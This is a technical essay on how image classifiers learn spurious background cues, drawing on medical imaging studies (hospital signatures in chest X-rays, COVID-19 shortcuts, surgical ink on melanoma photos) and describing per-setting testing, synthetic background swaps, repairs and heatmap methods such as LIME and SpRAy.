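Hospitals differ in their scanners and in how technicians position patients and mark the images. Disease rates also differ between hospitals, so a classifier that recognises the hospital may have a strong clue to the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

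The researchers scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A rule that ignores the lungs and flags every Mount Sinai X-ray has an AUC of about 0.86. Of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia at the NIH and Mount Sinai, it flags 14,515, or 91%. Of the 138,648 without pneumonia, it leaves 110,767, or 80%, unflagged. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of those two rates. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 for the same idea on their test set.

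A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixed test set from the two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 was high mostly because the two hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, so recognizing the hospital helped the network rank the patients. Within one hospital this doesn't help, and the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part of the test set and 0.733 on the NIH part. It couldn't help in Indiana either, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't by itself show that the network struggles in an unfamiliar place.

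A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians place in a corner of the picture to show the patient's left or right side. Covering the marker would not have been enough, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The marker is part of the background, but differences in scanners or image compression also affect the lungs, so a classifier could identify the hospital from the object itself.

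To test whether the hospital's signature affected the diagnosis, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. In the notation of Puli and colleagues, with the hospital as $Z$, only $P(Z \mid Y)$ changes from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
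|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on the mixed test set and in Indiana. The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored on the mixed test set and the wider the gap between that score and its score in Indiana. A developer who saw only the mixed test set would have chosen the network in the top row, which did worst in Indiana.

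This experiment is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers held the overall rate of disease constant and balanced it between men and women. It is weaker evidence that using this cue made the networks perform worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the top row (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819).

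The study can't fully explain the differences between the hospitals either. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, whereas most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which doctors use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports also used a looser definition of pneumonia. In two of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, the scores did not differ significantly.

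Keeping a classifier in one hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues realised only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one of them stored its images with the colours inverted.

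### COVID-19 and the source of the X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all the others from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained their own networks in the same way to see what they would learn. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, 2021).

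The first dataset combined COVID-19 X-rays from a repository of 408 images, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, with X-rays of other patients from the NIH. The second combined two collections from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset performed very well on held-out images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also performed much worse on the first dataset. The two Spanish collections still differed from each other, even though they came from the same region.

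DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks had the same problem, so the model's complexity did not cause it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the X-rays from scientific papers might have shown unusually clear cases, whereas the Spanish images were labeled from laboratory tests and included some from infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

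Heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the images and the patients' shoulders. The researchers checked some of these regions by editing the X-rays. When they swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first and rose by 13.85 for the second, the latter a roughly million-fold increase in the odds. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had far less effect, so editing an image can't by itself explain the result.

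This is stronger evidence about the cause than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, since the marker changed while the lungs stayed the same. It doesn't show that the markers caused the whole drop, and the networks also responded to signs of disease. When the researchers trained another kind of network to turn COVID-19-free images into convincing COVID-19 images, it changed the lungs in medically sensible ways as well as adding and removing markers.

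Later work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four sets of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast that would reveal the label. It found them in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, is related to a collection that DeGrave and colleagues used. The results need not conflict, because DeGrave and colleagues combined that collection with COVID-19-negative images from elsewhere. Also, a test for sharpness and contrast wouldn't detect differences in markers or posture.

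It is unclear whether any of these COVID-19 networks harmed patients. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a review a year into the pandemic found hardly any that were fit for clinical use, and it names reliance on cues such as text and posture as a major reason. The COVID-19 studies are therefore best read as failures of research models, many of which had seemed ready for hospitals based on their published scores.

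### Surgical ink and a marketed skin classifier

The clearest case involving a marketed product is a classifier for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. If they mark the worst-looking moles most often, ink becomes a sign of melanoma in a classifier's training photographs. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used 130 lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, and gave the classifier three versions of each picture.

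| Version of the pictures | Melanomas correctly flagged | Harmless moles correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% |
| Cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% |

The classifier wrongly flagged 58 of the 107 harmless moles when they were marked with ink, compared with 17 when they weren't. It didn't miss any marked melanomas, but in a clinic the false alarms could have led to dozens of unnecessary operations. The patients and lesions were the same in each version, so neither patient mix nor disease severity can explain the change. This makes the causal evidence much stronger than in any of the comparisons between hospitals.

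The classifier also classified more moles as benign in the cropped pictures than in the unmarked ones. Something else around the lesions may have caused errors, or the classifier may have been better at recognising lesions that appeared larger. The experiment doesn't show which. The ink, at least, is easy to avoid by photographing the mole before marking it. Healio, a medical news service, gave similar advice in the title of its 2019 report, *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training*.

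Winkler and colleagues tested the product under controlled conditions and don't report that it misdiagnosed patients in routine care. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) came closer to routine care in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, but their results show less about the cause of errors. They tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a marketed classifier built into a skin camera, at two clinics in Queensland, Australia. The doctors photographed 373 lesions they suspected of being melanoma and sent them all to a laboratory. The classifier flagged only 72 of the 114 melanomas (63.2%) and cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions (53.7%).

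Those figures are far below those in European and American studies of the same device, where it flagged 81.6% to 97.1% of melanomas. A distribution shift could explain the gap, and the sun-damaged skin around many Australian lesions might even act as a background cue, but nobody tested that by cropping the pictures or changing the surroundings. Harder cases could also explain the gap. Every lesion had already looked suspicious to an experienced doctor, so the harmless ones were probably harder than average to classify. Most of the melanomas were also at an early stage, when they are harder to recognise.

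The Australian result is not typical of the field either. The ASCO Post's *AI shows dermatologist level accuracy in melanoma diagnosis but needs validation* describes a review of 11 studies that followed more than 2,500 patients in all forward in time, and its title gives the general conclusion. The Australian result is worrying for a product on sale, but the doctors asked for the score only after each consultation, so the product's mistakes didn't affect anybody's treatment.

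### Why failures in service are hard to document

Few failures in service have been documented, but this is weak evidence that they are rare. Finding an error requires the correct answer, which often arrives late or not at all. The Australian study could count the 42 melanomas that the classifier missed only because the doctors removed every suspicious lesion regardless of its score. In a clinic that relied on the classifier to decide which lesions to remove, those 42 would have stayed on the patients, undiagnosed until something else prompted a laboratory test. The problem is milder with camera traps. Biologists traditionally collected the memory cards about once a month and sorted the pictures by hand. Replacing that sorting with a classifier also removes the check on the classifier's mistakes.

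Customers who notice a mistake will usually see it as a single odd result. Spotting a pattern like the ink requires many such results, and the manufacturer is most likely to collect them. Manufacturers seldom publish their products' errors and may simply correct the next version. Outsiders can still test a product if they can obtain its scores, as Winkler and colleagues did, but without the training images they have to guess which backgrounds might mislead it.

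Even a well-measured drop in accuracy rarely has a single cause. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 classifier on two collections of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second, which included images from almost a year later. Over that time, the patients, the treatment and the equipment could all have changed.

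A change of camera can be enough to make a classifier less accurate. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* tested a skin classifier on magnified images, the kind it had trained on, and on ordinary close-up photographs of the same 350 lesions. The classifier was right for 79.7% of the magnified images and 68.9% of the close-ups, and the share of cancerous and precancerous lesions it missed rose from 11.8% to 39.5%. The close-ups show more of the surrounding skin, but they also differ in magnification and lighting. A clinic that saw a similar drop after changing its camera could not tell from its records alone how much of it came from the background.

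Some failures would not lower the measured accuracy. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore often show the tube, and a classifier may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could still score well at many hospitals, because doctors there use the same treatment. In an emergency department, however, it might miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

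## Testing a classifier on backgrounds chosen in advance

Someone who knows where a classifier will be used can test it on backgrounds from that place before installing it. At the motorway toll, this means testing it on boats on trailers and reporting its accuracy on them separately from its accuracy on boats on water. The test can only find problems with backgrounds that somebody thought to include, but it measures those problems directly, and nobody needs to know how the network reaches its answers.

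### The class-by-setting table

The developer starts by listing the settings in which the classifier will work. The toll's staff can supply most of the list, because they know that the estuary is visible from some lanes, the camera runs all night and it snows a few days a year. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that testers also need to estimate how often a system will meet conditions that differ from its training data, and by how much. He suggests that testers may only be able to sort conditions into rough levels, from "in-distribution" to "very far", with a required accuracy for each.

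Next, the developer pairs every setting with every class and counts the images in each pair, or group. In the invented table below, the developer has split one pool of images at random and kept 2% for testing. Each cell shows the number of training images, followed by the number of test images.

| Setting | Boat | Lorry | Caravan |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or in front of water | 9,500 / 190 | 40 / 1 | 60 / 1 |
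| Dry road by day | 480 / 10 | 7,600 / 152 | 6,900 / 138 |
| Road at night | 0 / 0 | 1,900 / 38 | 300 / 6 |
| Snow on the road | 20 / 0 | 460 / 9 | 240 / 5 |

The test set has 550 images, but half of the twelve cells have six or fewer. It has no boats on the road at night, so a classifier could get a perfect overall score and still fail on all of them. A classifier that relies on water to recognise boats may also label a lorry in front of water as a boat, and a single test image would probably not be enough to detect this.

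The best way to fill a cell is to photograph real vehicles. The toll's camera can record for a few weeks before the classifier is used to charge anybody. If four boats on trailers pass each day, collecting 139 of them takes about five weeks. Searching the web for the missing combinations, as was done for FOCUS, is faster, but the photos come from other cameras and angles. Some cells may not be worth filling. For example, boats in snow might pass the toll only twice a year, and the developer can leave that cell empty as long as the report of the results marks it as untested.

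The results should give the accuracy in each cell, the number of images tested and a confidence interval. If the classifier gets 56 of 139 boats on trailers right, its accuracy there is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 32% to 49%. Weighting each cell's accuracy by the cell's expected share of traffic then gives an estimate of overall accuracy at the toll.

### How many images a cell needs

Suppose the true accuracy in a cell is $p$ and the developer wants to measure it to within a margin $d$ at 95% confidence. The number of independent images this takes is approximately

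$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, $n$ is 138.3, so the developer needs 139 boats on trailers. If 5% of the boats in a pool are on trailers, a random sample must contain about $138.3 / 0.05 \approx 2{,}770$ boats to include that many on average. Collecting boats on trailers deliberately therefore takes about one-twentieth as many images.

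The number of images needed for a given margin of error depends on the classifier's accuracy, which nobody knows before the test. If the accuracy turns out to be 40%, 139 images give a margin of 8 points and 369 images give a margin of 5 points.

When a test has many cells, the lowest measured accuracy tends to be too low. If the true accuracy were 90% in all twelve cells and each had 139 images, the worst cell would score about 86% on average. The developer should therefore retest a low-scoring cell on new pictures before changing the classifier. To be 95% confident that all twelve measurements are within 5 points of the truth, the developer needs about 296 images per cell, a figure that comes from dividing the permitted 5% risk of error among the cells.

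A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. A classifier that errs on 3% of images will classify 100 images in a row correctly about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$), so a classifier that makes no errors on 100 images could still have an error rate of about 3%. In general, a perfect score on $n$ images is consistent with an error rate of up to about $3/n$.

This matters for equipment that lives depend on. Lohn cites an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508. For systems in occasional use, its strictest level is around one failure in 10,000 uses, and demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 test images without an error. He also calculates that a classifier handling ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even the lowest level in aviation, one failure in a thousand hours. By the rule above, confirming this would take about 100 million images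 without an error. But such standards apply to whole systems, so a second sensor or a human check can make up for a less reliable classifier.

All these numbers hold only if the images are independent, and frames of the same boat are not. If each boat appears in $m$ frames, and the results for frames of the same boat have a correlation of $\rho$, the developer needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many images. With ten frames per boat and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the developer needs about 765 frames of 77 boats instead of one picture each of 139 boats.

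### Holding out whole places

If the pictures come from ten harbours, the usual random split puts every harbour in both the training set and the test set. A classifier that has learned to associate a particular quay with boats then scores higher on the test, although the quay won't help it anywhere else. Beery and colleagues' wildlife classifier had an error rate more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones, and a random split would have hidden the difference.

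The remedy is to assign whole places to either training or testing. For the toll, that could mean training on seven harbours and testing on the other three. X-rays should be split by hospital, and pictures from the web might be split by photographer or website. Pictures of the same boat or patient should also stay on one side of the split.

Developers use a validation set of images to choose between versions of a classifier. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that if these images come from the same pool as the training images, they may contain the same spurious correlations. A developer who picks the version with the highest validation accuracy may then be picking the one that relies most on the background.

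The number of places matters as well as the number of images. Suppose accuracy varies from toll to toll with a standard deviation of 10 points. Thousands of pictures from one toll would measure accuracy there precisely but would be a poor guide to accuracy at the next. The average over four tolls has a standard error of about 5 points, however many pictures each one supplies. If the classifier will only work at one toll, the developer should test it on pictures from that toll and hold out whole weeks instead of places.

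A test that holds out places still needs the class-by-setting table. Boats in a new harbour are still afloat, so a classifier that relies on water would pass a test on three unfamiliar harbours. The split prevents the classifier from benefiting by recognising a particular quay, and the table makes sure that the test includes boats on trailers.

### Cutting, filling and pasting

Developers can make synthetic images when real photographs of an object and background together are too hard to get. The older method, which ImageNet-OOC1k uses, combines segmentation (marking which pixels belong to the object) with inpainting and pasting.

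A segmentation mask that is too tight cuts off part of the object, and one that is too loose includes a strip of the old background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found that tight masks lowered accuracy sharply when used to make training images, while loose ones did little harm. Loose masks are more of a problem in a test, because a rim of water around a boat is the cue that the developer wants to remove. Bersch and colleagues had a person supervise the inpainting because automatic filling often left repeated textures, implausible structures or remnants of the object.

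Even careful pasting also can't restore parts of an object that were hidden in the original photograph. In a photograph of a boat on water, the lower hull is below the surface, so the boat ends at the waterline when it is pasted onto tarmac, and it has no trailer under it. Such a picture can show whether removing the water changes the classifier's answer, but it's a poor substitute for a photograph of a boat on a trailer. For the toll, it would be better to cut out boats already on trailers and paste them onto water, roads and car parks.

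### Edits by image generators

A newer method is to give an image editor a photograph and a written instruction, such as "put this boat on a trailer on a motorway at night". The editor can match the lighting, add shadows and draw the missing part of the hull, but it risks changing the boat as well.

*ObjectCompose* (2024) is an early method of this kind. It uses a mask to keep the object unchanged and redraws everything else from a description of the scene, using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It can also search for backgrounds that make a classifier fail, but results on these worst cases can't be used to estimate the classifier's accuracy in use.

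Newer editors need less preparation but still make many mistakes. In *TECCI* (2026), people judged whether five leading editors followed the instruction, left the rest of the picture alone and made the result look good. No editor had an overall success rate above 22%, and Google's Nano Banana Pro did best. The editors were better at following instructions than at limiting their changes, and they had trouble with pictures of nature and architecture, which are common backgrounds. The benchmark's edits are tricky by design, so a plain change of background may well succeed more often. Empty backgrounds are harder to make because they require removing objects, which *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) lists among the hardest tasks for current editors.

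Developers therefore need to check each edit. *SABRE* (2026), an automatic pipeline for making test images, uses prompts that tell the editor what to keep as well as what to change. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses a second model to answer questions about the edited picture and detect unwanted changes, such as a needlessly altered flag. People then look at the pictures that pass. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies a pixel-level check to edits by the recent editors FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. Software marks the region that should change, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside. For a background swap, the object must stay the same.

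A classifier may make different errors on generated images than on real ones, even when the generated images look convincing. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a classifier could tell real images from generated ones with very high confidence. The researchers also deliberately trained a model to be right on generated images and wrong on real ones, and a test on generated images alone could not have revealed this failure. However, for models trained in the normal way on generated images, the error on generated test images gave a rough indication of the error on real ones.

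Results on real and generated images agree more closely in medical imaging. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested the same disease classifiers on 16,761 real images and on as many generated ones with the same mix of patients. The classifiers were 99.6% accurate on the real images and 98.7% accurate on the generated ones. Agreement within subgroups depended on the subgroup's size, which is a problem because developers most need generated images for small groups.

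Generated images of a rare group are also hard to check against real ones. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compared the two for chest X-rays, but one real test set had only 6 to 18 images in its sparsest groups. Even with 18 images, an accuracy of 90% can be measured only to within about 14 percentage points.

At the toll, the developer could make synthetic pictures for cells that already have plenty of real ones, such as lorries on dry roads, and compare the classifier's accuracy on the two sets. If the accuracies are similar, the developer can put more trust in the synthetic pictures that fill the empty cells, although the image editor might still be worse at boats than at lorries.

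### Controls for made images

If accuracy falls on artificial images, the new background is only one possible reason. The table lists others and ways to check for them.

| Other possible reason for the drop | Control |
|---|---|
| Hard edges, missing shadows or wrong lighting | Paste the object in the same way onto another background that is usual for its class |
| A different size or position | Keep both the same on the usual and the unusual background |
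| Damage to the object | Compare the cutout on plain grey with the original photograph |
| Something in the new background that fits another label | Show the background without the object to the classifier and to a person |

ImageNet-9's Mixed-Same pictures provide the first control. Bersch and colleagues also varied size, position, brightness and rotation at random, regardless of how much the background differed from the object's usual one. Afterwards they checked 18 properties of the pasted pictures, such as the object's area and the complexity of its outline, and found that none was noticeably related to that difference. No single property accounted for more than about 0.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy.

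The plain grey control removes helpful context as well as revealing damage from the cutout, so a drop on grey could come from either or both. Asking people to name the cutouts helps to separate these causes. *CI-JEPA* (2026) compares the effect of changing the background in pictures of flowers with the effect of covering the flower's centre. It measures changes in a network's internal features instead of its answers, but the same comparison can be applied to a toll classifier, which should react much more to a covered hull than to a new road surface.

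It is best to put every object on both backgrounds, because differences between objects then cancel out. Let $b$ be the number of objects that the classifier gets right only on the usual background, and $c$ the number it gets right only on the unusual one. With $n$ objects, the drop in accuracy and its 95% margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose a developer tests the classifier on 139 boats, each shown on both water and tarmac, and it recognises 30 only on water and 4 only on tarmac. Its accuracy is 18.7 percentage points lower on tarmac, with a margin of error of 7.6 points. If the developer had used different boats for the two backgrounds, the same accuracies would have given a margin of about 9 points.

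### Several cues after every repair

A classifier that no longer relies on water may rely more on something else. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied this with UrbanCars, a set of pictures they made by pasting a car and a second object onto a city or country background. The task is to tell city cars, such as saloons and hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as pickup trucks and vans. The second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, is to the right of the car. The background and the second object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of them.

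The table shows accuracy after ordinary training and after training with group DRO. This method, from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper, concentrates on the group with the highest loss. It needs labels for the cues, and Li and colleagues gave it labels for the background, the second object or both. Their paper reports differences from in-distribution accuracy, which are converted back to accuracies in the table.

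| Training | In-distribution | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

The repair that used only background labels raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds by 9.5 points but lowered accuracy on unusual objects by 17.3. A developer who tested only the backgrounds would have called it a success. One who checked only worst-group accuracy could have missed the problem too, because accuracy rose on the hardest pictures, those with two unusual cues.

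Other methods improved results on both cues a little. With a method that Li and colleagues designed to do this, accuracy on all three kinds of unusual picture came within 6 points of in-distribution accuracy. The method trains a separate last layer for each cue on pictures in which that cue has been altered, so the developer must know the cues in advance.

Their evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to test pictures makes networks more likely to classify them as cartons. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered backgrounds reduced its background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points. But after retraining, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30 before, which suggests the network relied on it more. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class,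 so that 6-point increase amounts to three pictures.

After every repair, testers should retest all the known cues, including those that caused no trouble before. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of cues, and three cues with two values each give eight per class. Testing the original combination, each cue changed alone, and all three changed together takes only five. Random sampling is impractical for the rarest combinations. If a combination makes up 0.25% of a class, getting 139 pictures of it would take about 55,000 pictures of that class.

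### Repairs after a failed test

If the classifier fails on boats on trailers, the simplest fix is to add real pictures of them and retrain. When the developer can't get enough, background swaps can also serve as training images. Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap makes them automatically. For Waterbirds, they marked which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in 287 pictures and trained a small network to do the same for the rest. A second network filled in the backgrounds. During training, each bird appeared on backgrounds drawn from both classes, so the background no longer predicted the label.

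When the Waterbirds training set had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, while AutoBackSwap reached 92.2%. Last-layer retraining, which did well when the training images included these exceptions, scored only 15.1% without them. The method of filling the missing region mattered surprisingly little, as using the picture's average colour lowered the score by only about 2 points.

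These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the Waterbirds test images were also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The other datasets were not made by pasting, and results on them were mixed. On a new set of generated pictures of cars, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. An older method that used exact outlines of the vehicles did equally well. In the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was still only 64.3%.

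Fully generated training images are another option. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025), worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was between 87.8% and 89.3%, and generating 20,000 images worked no better than generating 5,000.

AutoBackSwap only helps with backgrounds, and the developer must already suspect them. Bender and colleagues' method instead searches for the weakness by generating counterexamples. A generator makes a small change to each training picture that flips the classifier's prediction. A "teacher", who may be a person, then decides whether the change affected what the label describes. If the classifier stops classifying a picture as "boat" because the generator removed the water, the teacher keeps the label "boat" and the picture joins the training set. If the generator turned the boat into a caravan, the picture gets the new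 label. The classifier then trains on the enlarged set, and the process repeats.

They tested the method on five datasets, using 1,000 images for four of them, and averaged the accuracies on the four groups. On cancer slides where the hospital was a misleading cue, the average rose from 55.3% to 78.7%, although a competing method reached 81.3%. In an industrial task with 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, where size was the misleading cue, it rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, the best result of any method. These averages aren't comparable with AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracies.

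In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network, trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. Human teachers also improved the classifier, but the researchers tested them only on simple pictures of squares. A teacher who answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing. The choice of generator also mattered, since two of the three alternatives the researchers tried gave no improvement on the squares.

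Any of these repairs requires a fresh test set. Once a developer has used the 139 pictures of boats on trailers to choose a repair, accuracy on those pictures is no longer a fair measure of it. If ten repaired versions all have a true accuracy of 70% on boats on trailers, the best of them will score about 76% on those pictures by luck alone. The developer should therefore set aside a second batch at the start, from places that appear in neither the training set nor the first test. The final test should also include real photographs, because a classifier trained on pasted pictures may have learned to recognise the pasting.

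### What EU law requires of the data

Article 10(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires training, validation and test data to take into account the particular features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which a system is meant to work, as far as its intended purpose requires. The rule covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. For a skin classifier meant for Queensland, those features would presumably include sun-damaged skin.

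The rule does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A skin classifier sold as a medical device would usually come under the later date. A classifier that only sets a toll charge is probably not high-risk.

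Article 10(4) doesn't specify a number of images or require a separate accuracy figure for each setting. A table showing the number of images and the accuracy for each class in each setting would be good evidence of compliance, but a developer could probably satisfy the wording with much less.

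## Finding background cues that nobody thought to test

A table of classes and settings covers only the settings somebody lists. The toll's staff would think of water, night and snow, but probably not of the logo a boat dealer puts in the corner of every photograph on its website. If many of the training pictures of boats came from that website, the logo could also be a background cue.

Developers can look for background cues without a list of candidates in three main ways. They can make heatmaps, which need only the classifier and some images. They can inspect the features inside the network and ask people what each one responds to. Or they can collect labelled images that the classifier gets wrong and look for groups with something in common. With all three methods, a person has to decide whether the results point to a background cue.

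### Heatmaps made by hiding parts of an image

LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier. To explain why a classifier called a picture "boat", it goes through five steps:

1. Divide the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its probability of "boat".
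4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Highlight the patches with the largest positive weights in the linear model.

To explain a picture $x$, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the simple model $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(g) + \text{penalty}(g)$$

The penalty is there to keep $g$ simple. If $f$ is the classifier's probability, the loss measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on pictures close to $x$:

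$$\text{loss}(g) = \sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z'_i)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z_i$ is an altered copy, and $z'_i$ lists a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one. The model is $g(z'_i) = w \cdot z'_i$, so each patch has one weight. $D$ is a distance between pictures, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls as it becomes less like the original. The penalty rules out any model that uses more than $K$ patches. Finding the best $K$ patches exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and calculates their weights by least squares. On 2016 hardware, explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

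Suppose a picture has only two patches, a hull and some water. The classifier assigns "boat" a probability of 0.90 when both are visible, 0.65 with only the water, 0.25 with only the hull and 0 with neither. Weights of 0.65 for the water and 0.25 for the hull reproduce all four probabilities when added for the visible patches, so the explanation correctly attributes most of the prediction to the water.

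Now suppose the probability is 0.90 when both patches are visible and 0 otherwise. No pair of weights can reproduce that. If all four copies count equally, the best fit is 0.30 for each patch, which predicts only 0.60 for the full picture. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not describe a classifier faithfully when patches interact like this. They suggest measuring how well the linear model's predictions match the classifier's on the altered copies and reporting that figure to the user.

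LIME also can't detect a cue that is spread over the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". Every patch has the brown tint, so hiding some patches doesn't reveal that the tint matters. The darkness of a night picture at the toll would cause the same problem.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

A developer with 10,000 boat pictures can't study the heatmap for every one. SP-LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, picks a small, varied set of explanations to look at. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* describes spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups for a person to examine.

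SpRAy first uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that marked the water below boats in PASCAL VOC, to make a heatmap for every picture of a class. It shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and uses spectral clustering to group similar ones. The clustering also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large gap between two successive eigenvalues indicates that the heatmaps form clearly separate groups. Because SpRAy compares heatmaps instead of photographs, it can group two pictures that look very different if the classifier relied on the same region in both.

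SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding surroundings. In the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it relied on a copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC carry this tag, which had gone unnoticed among the collection's 9,963 photographs until researchers examined heatmaps.

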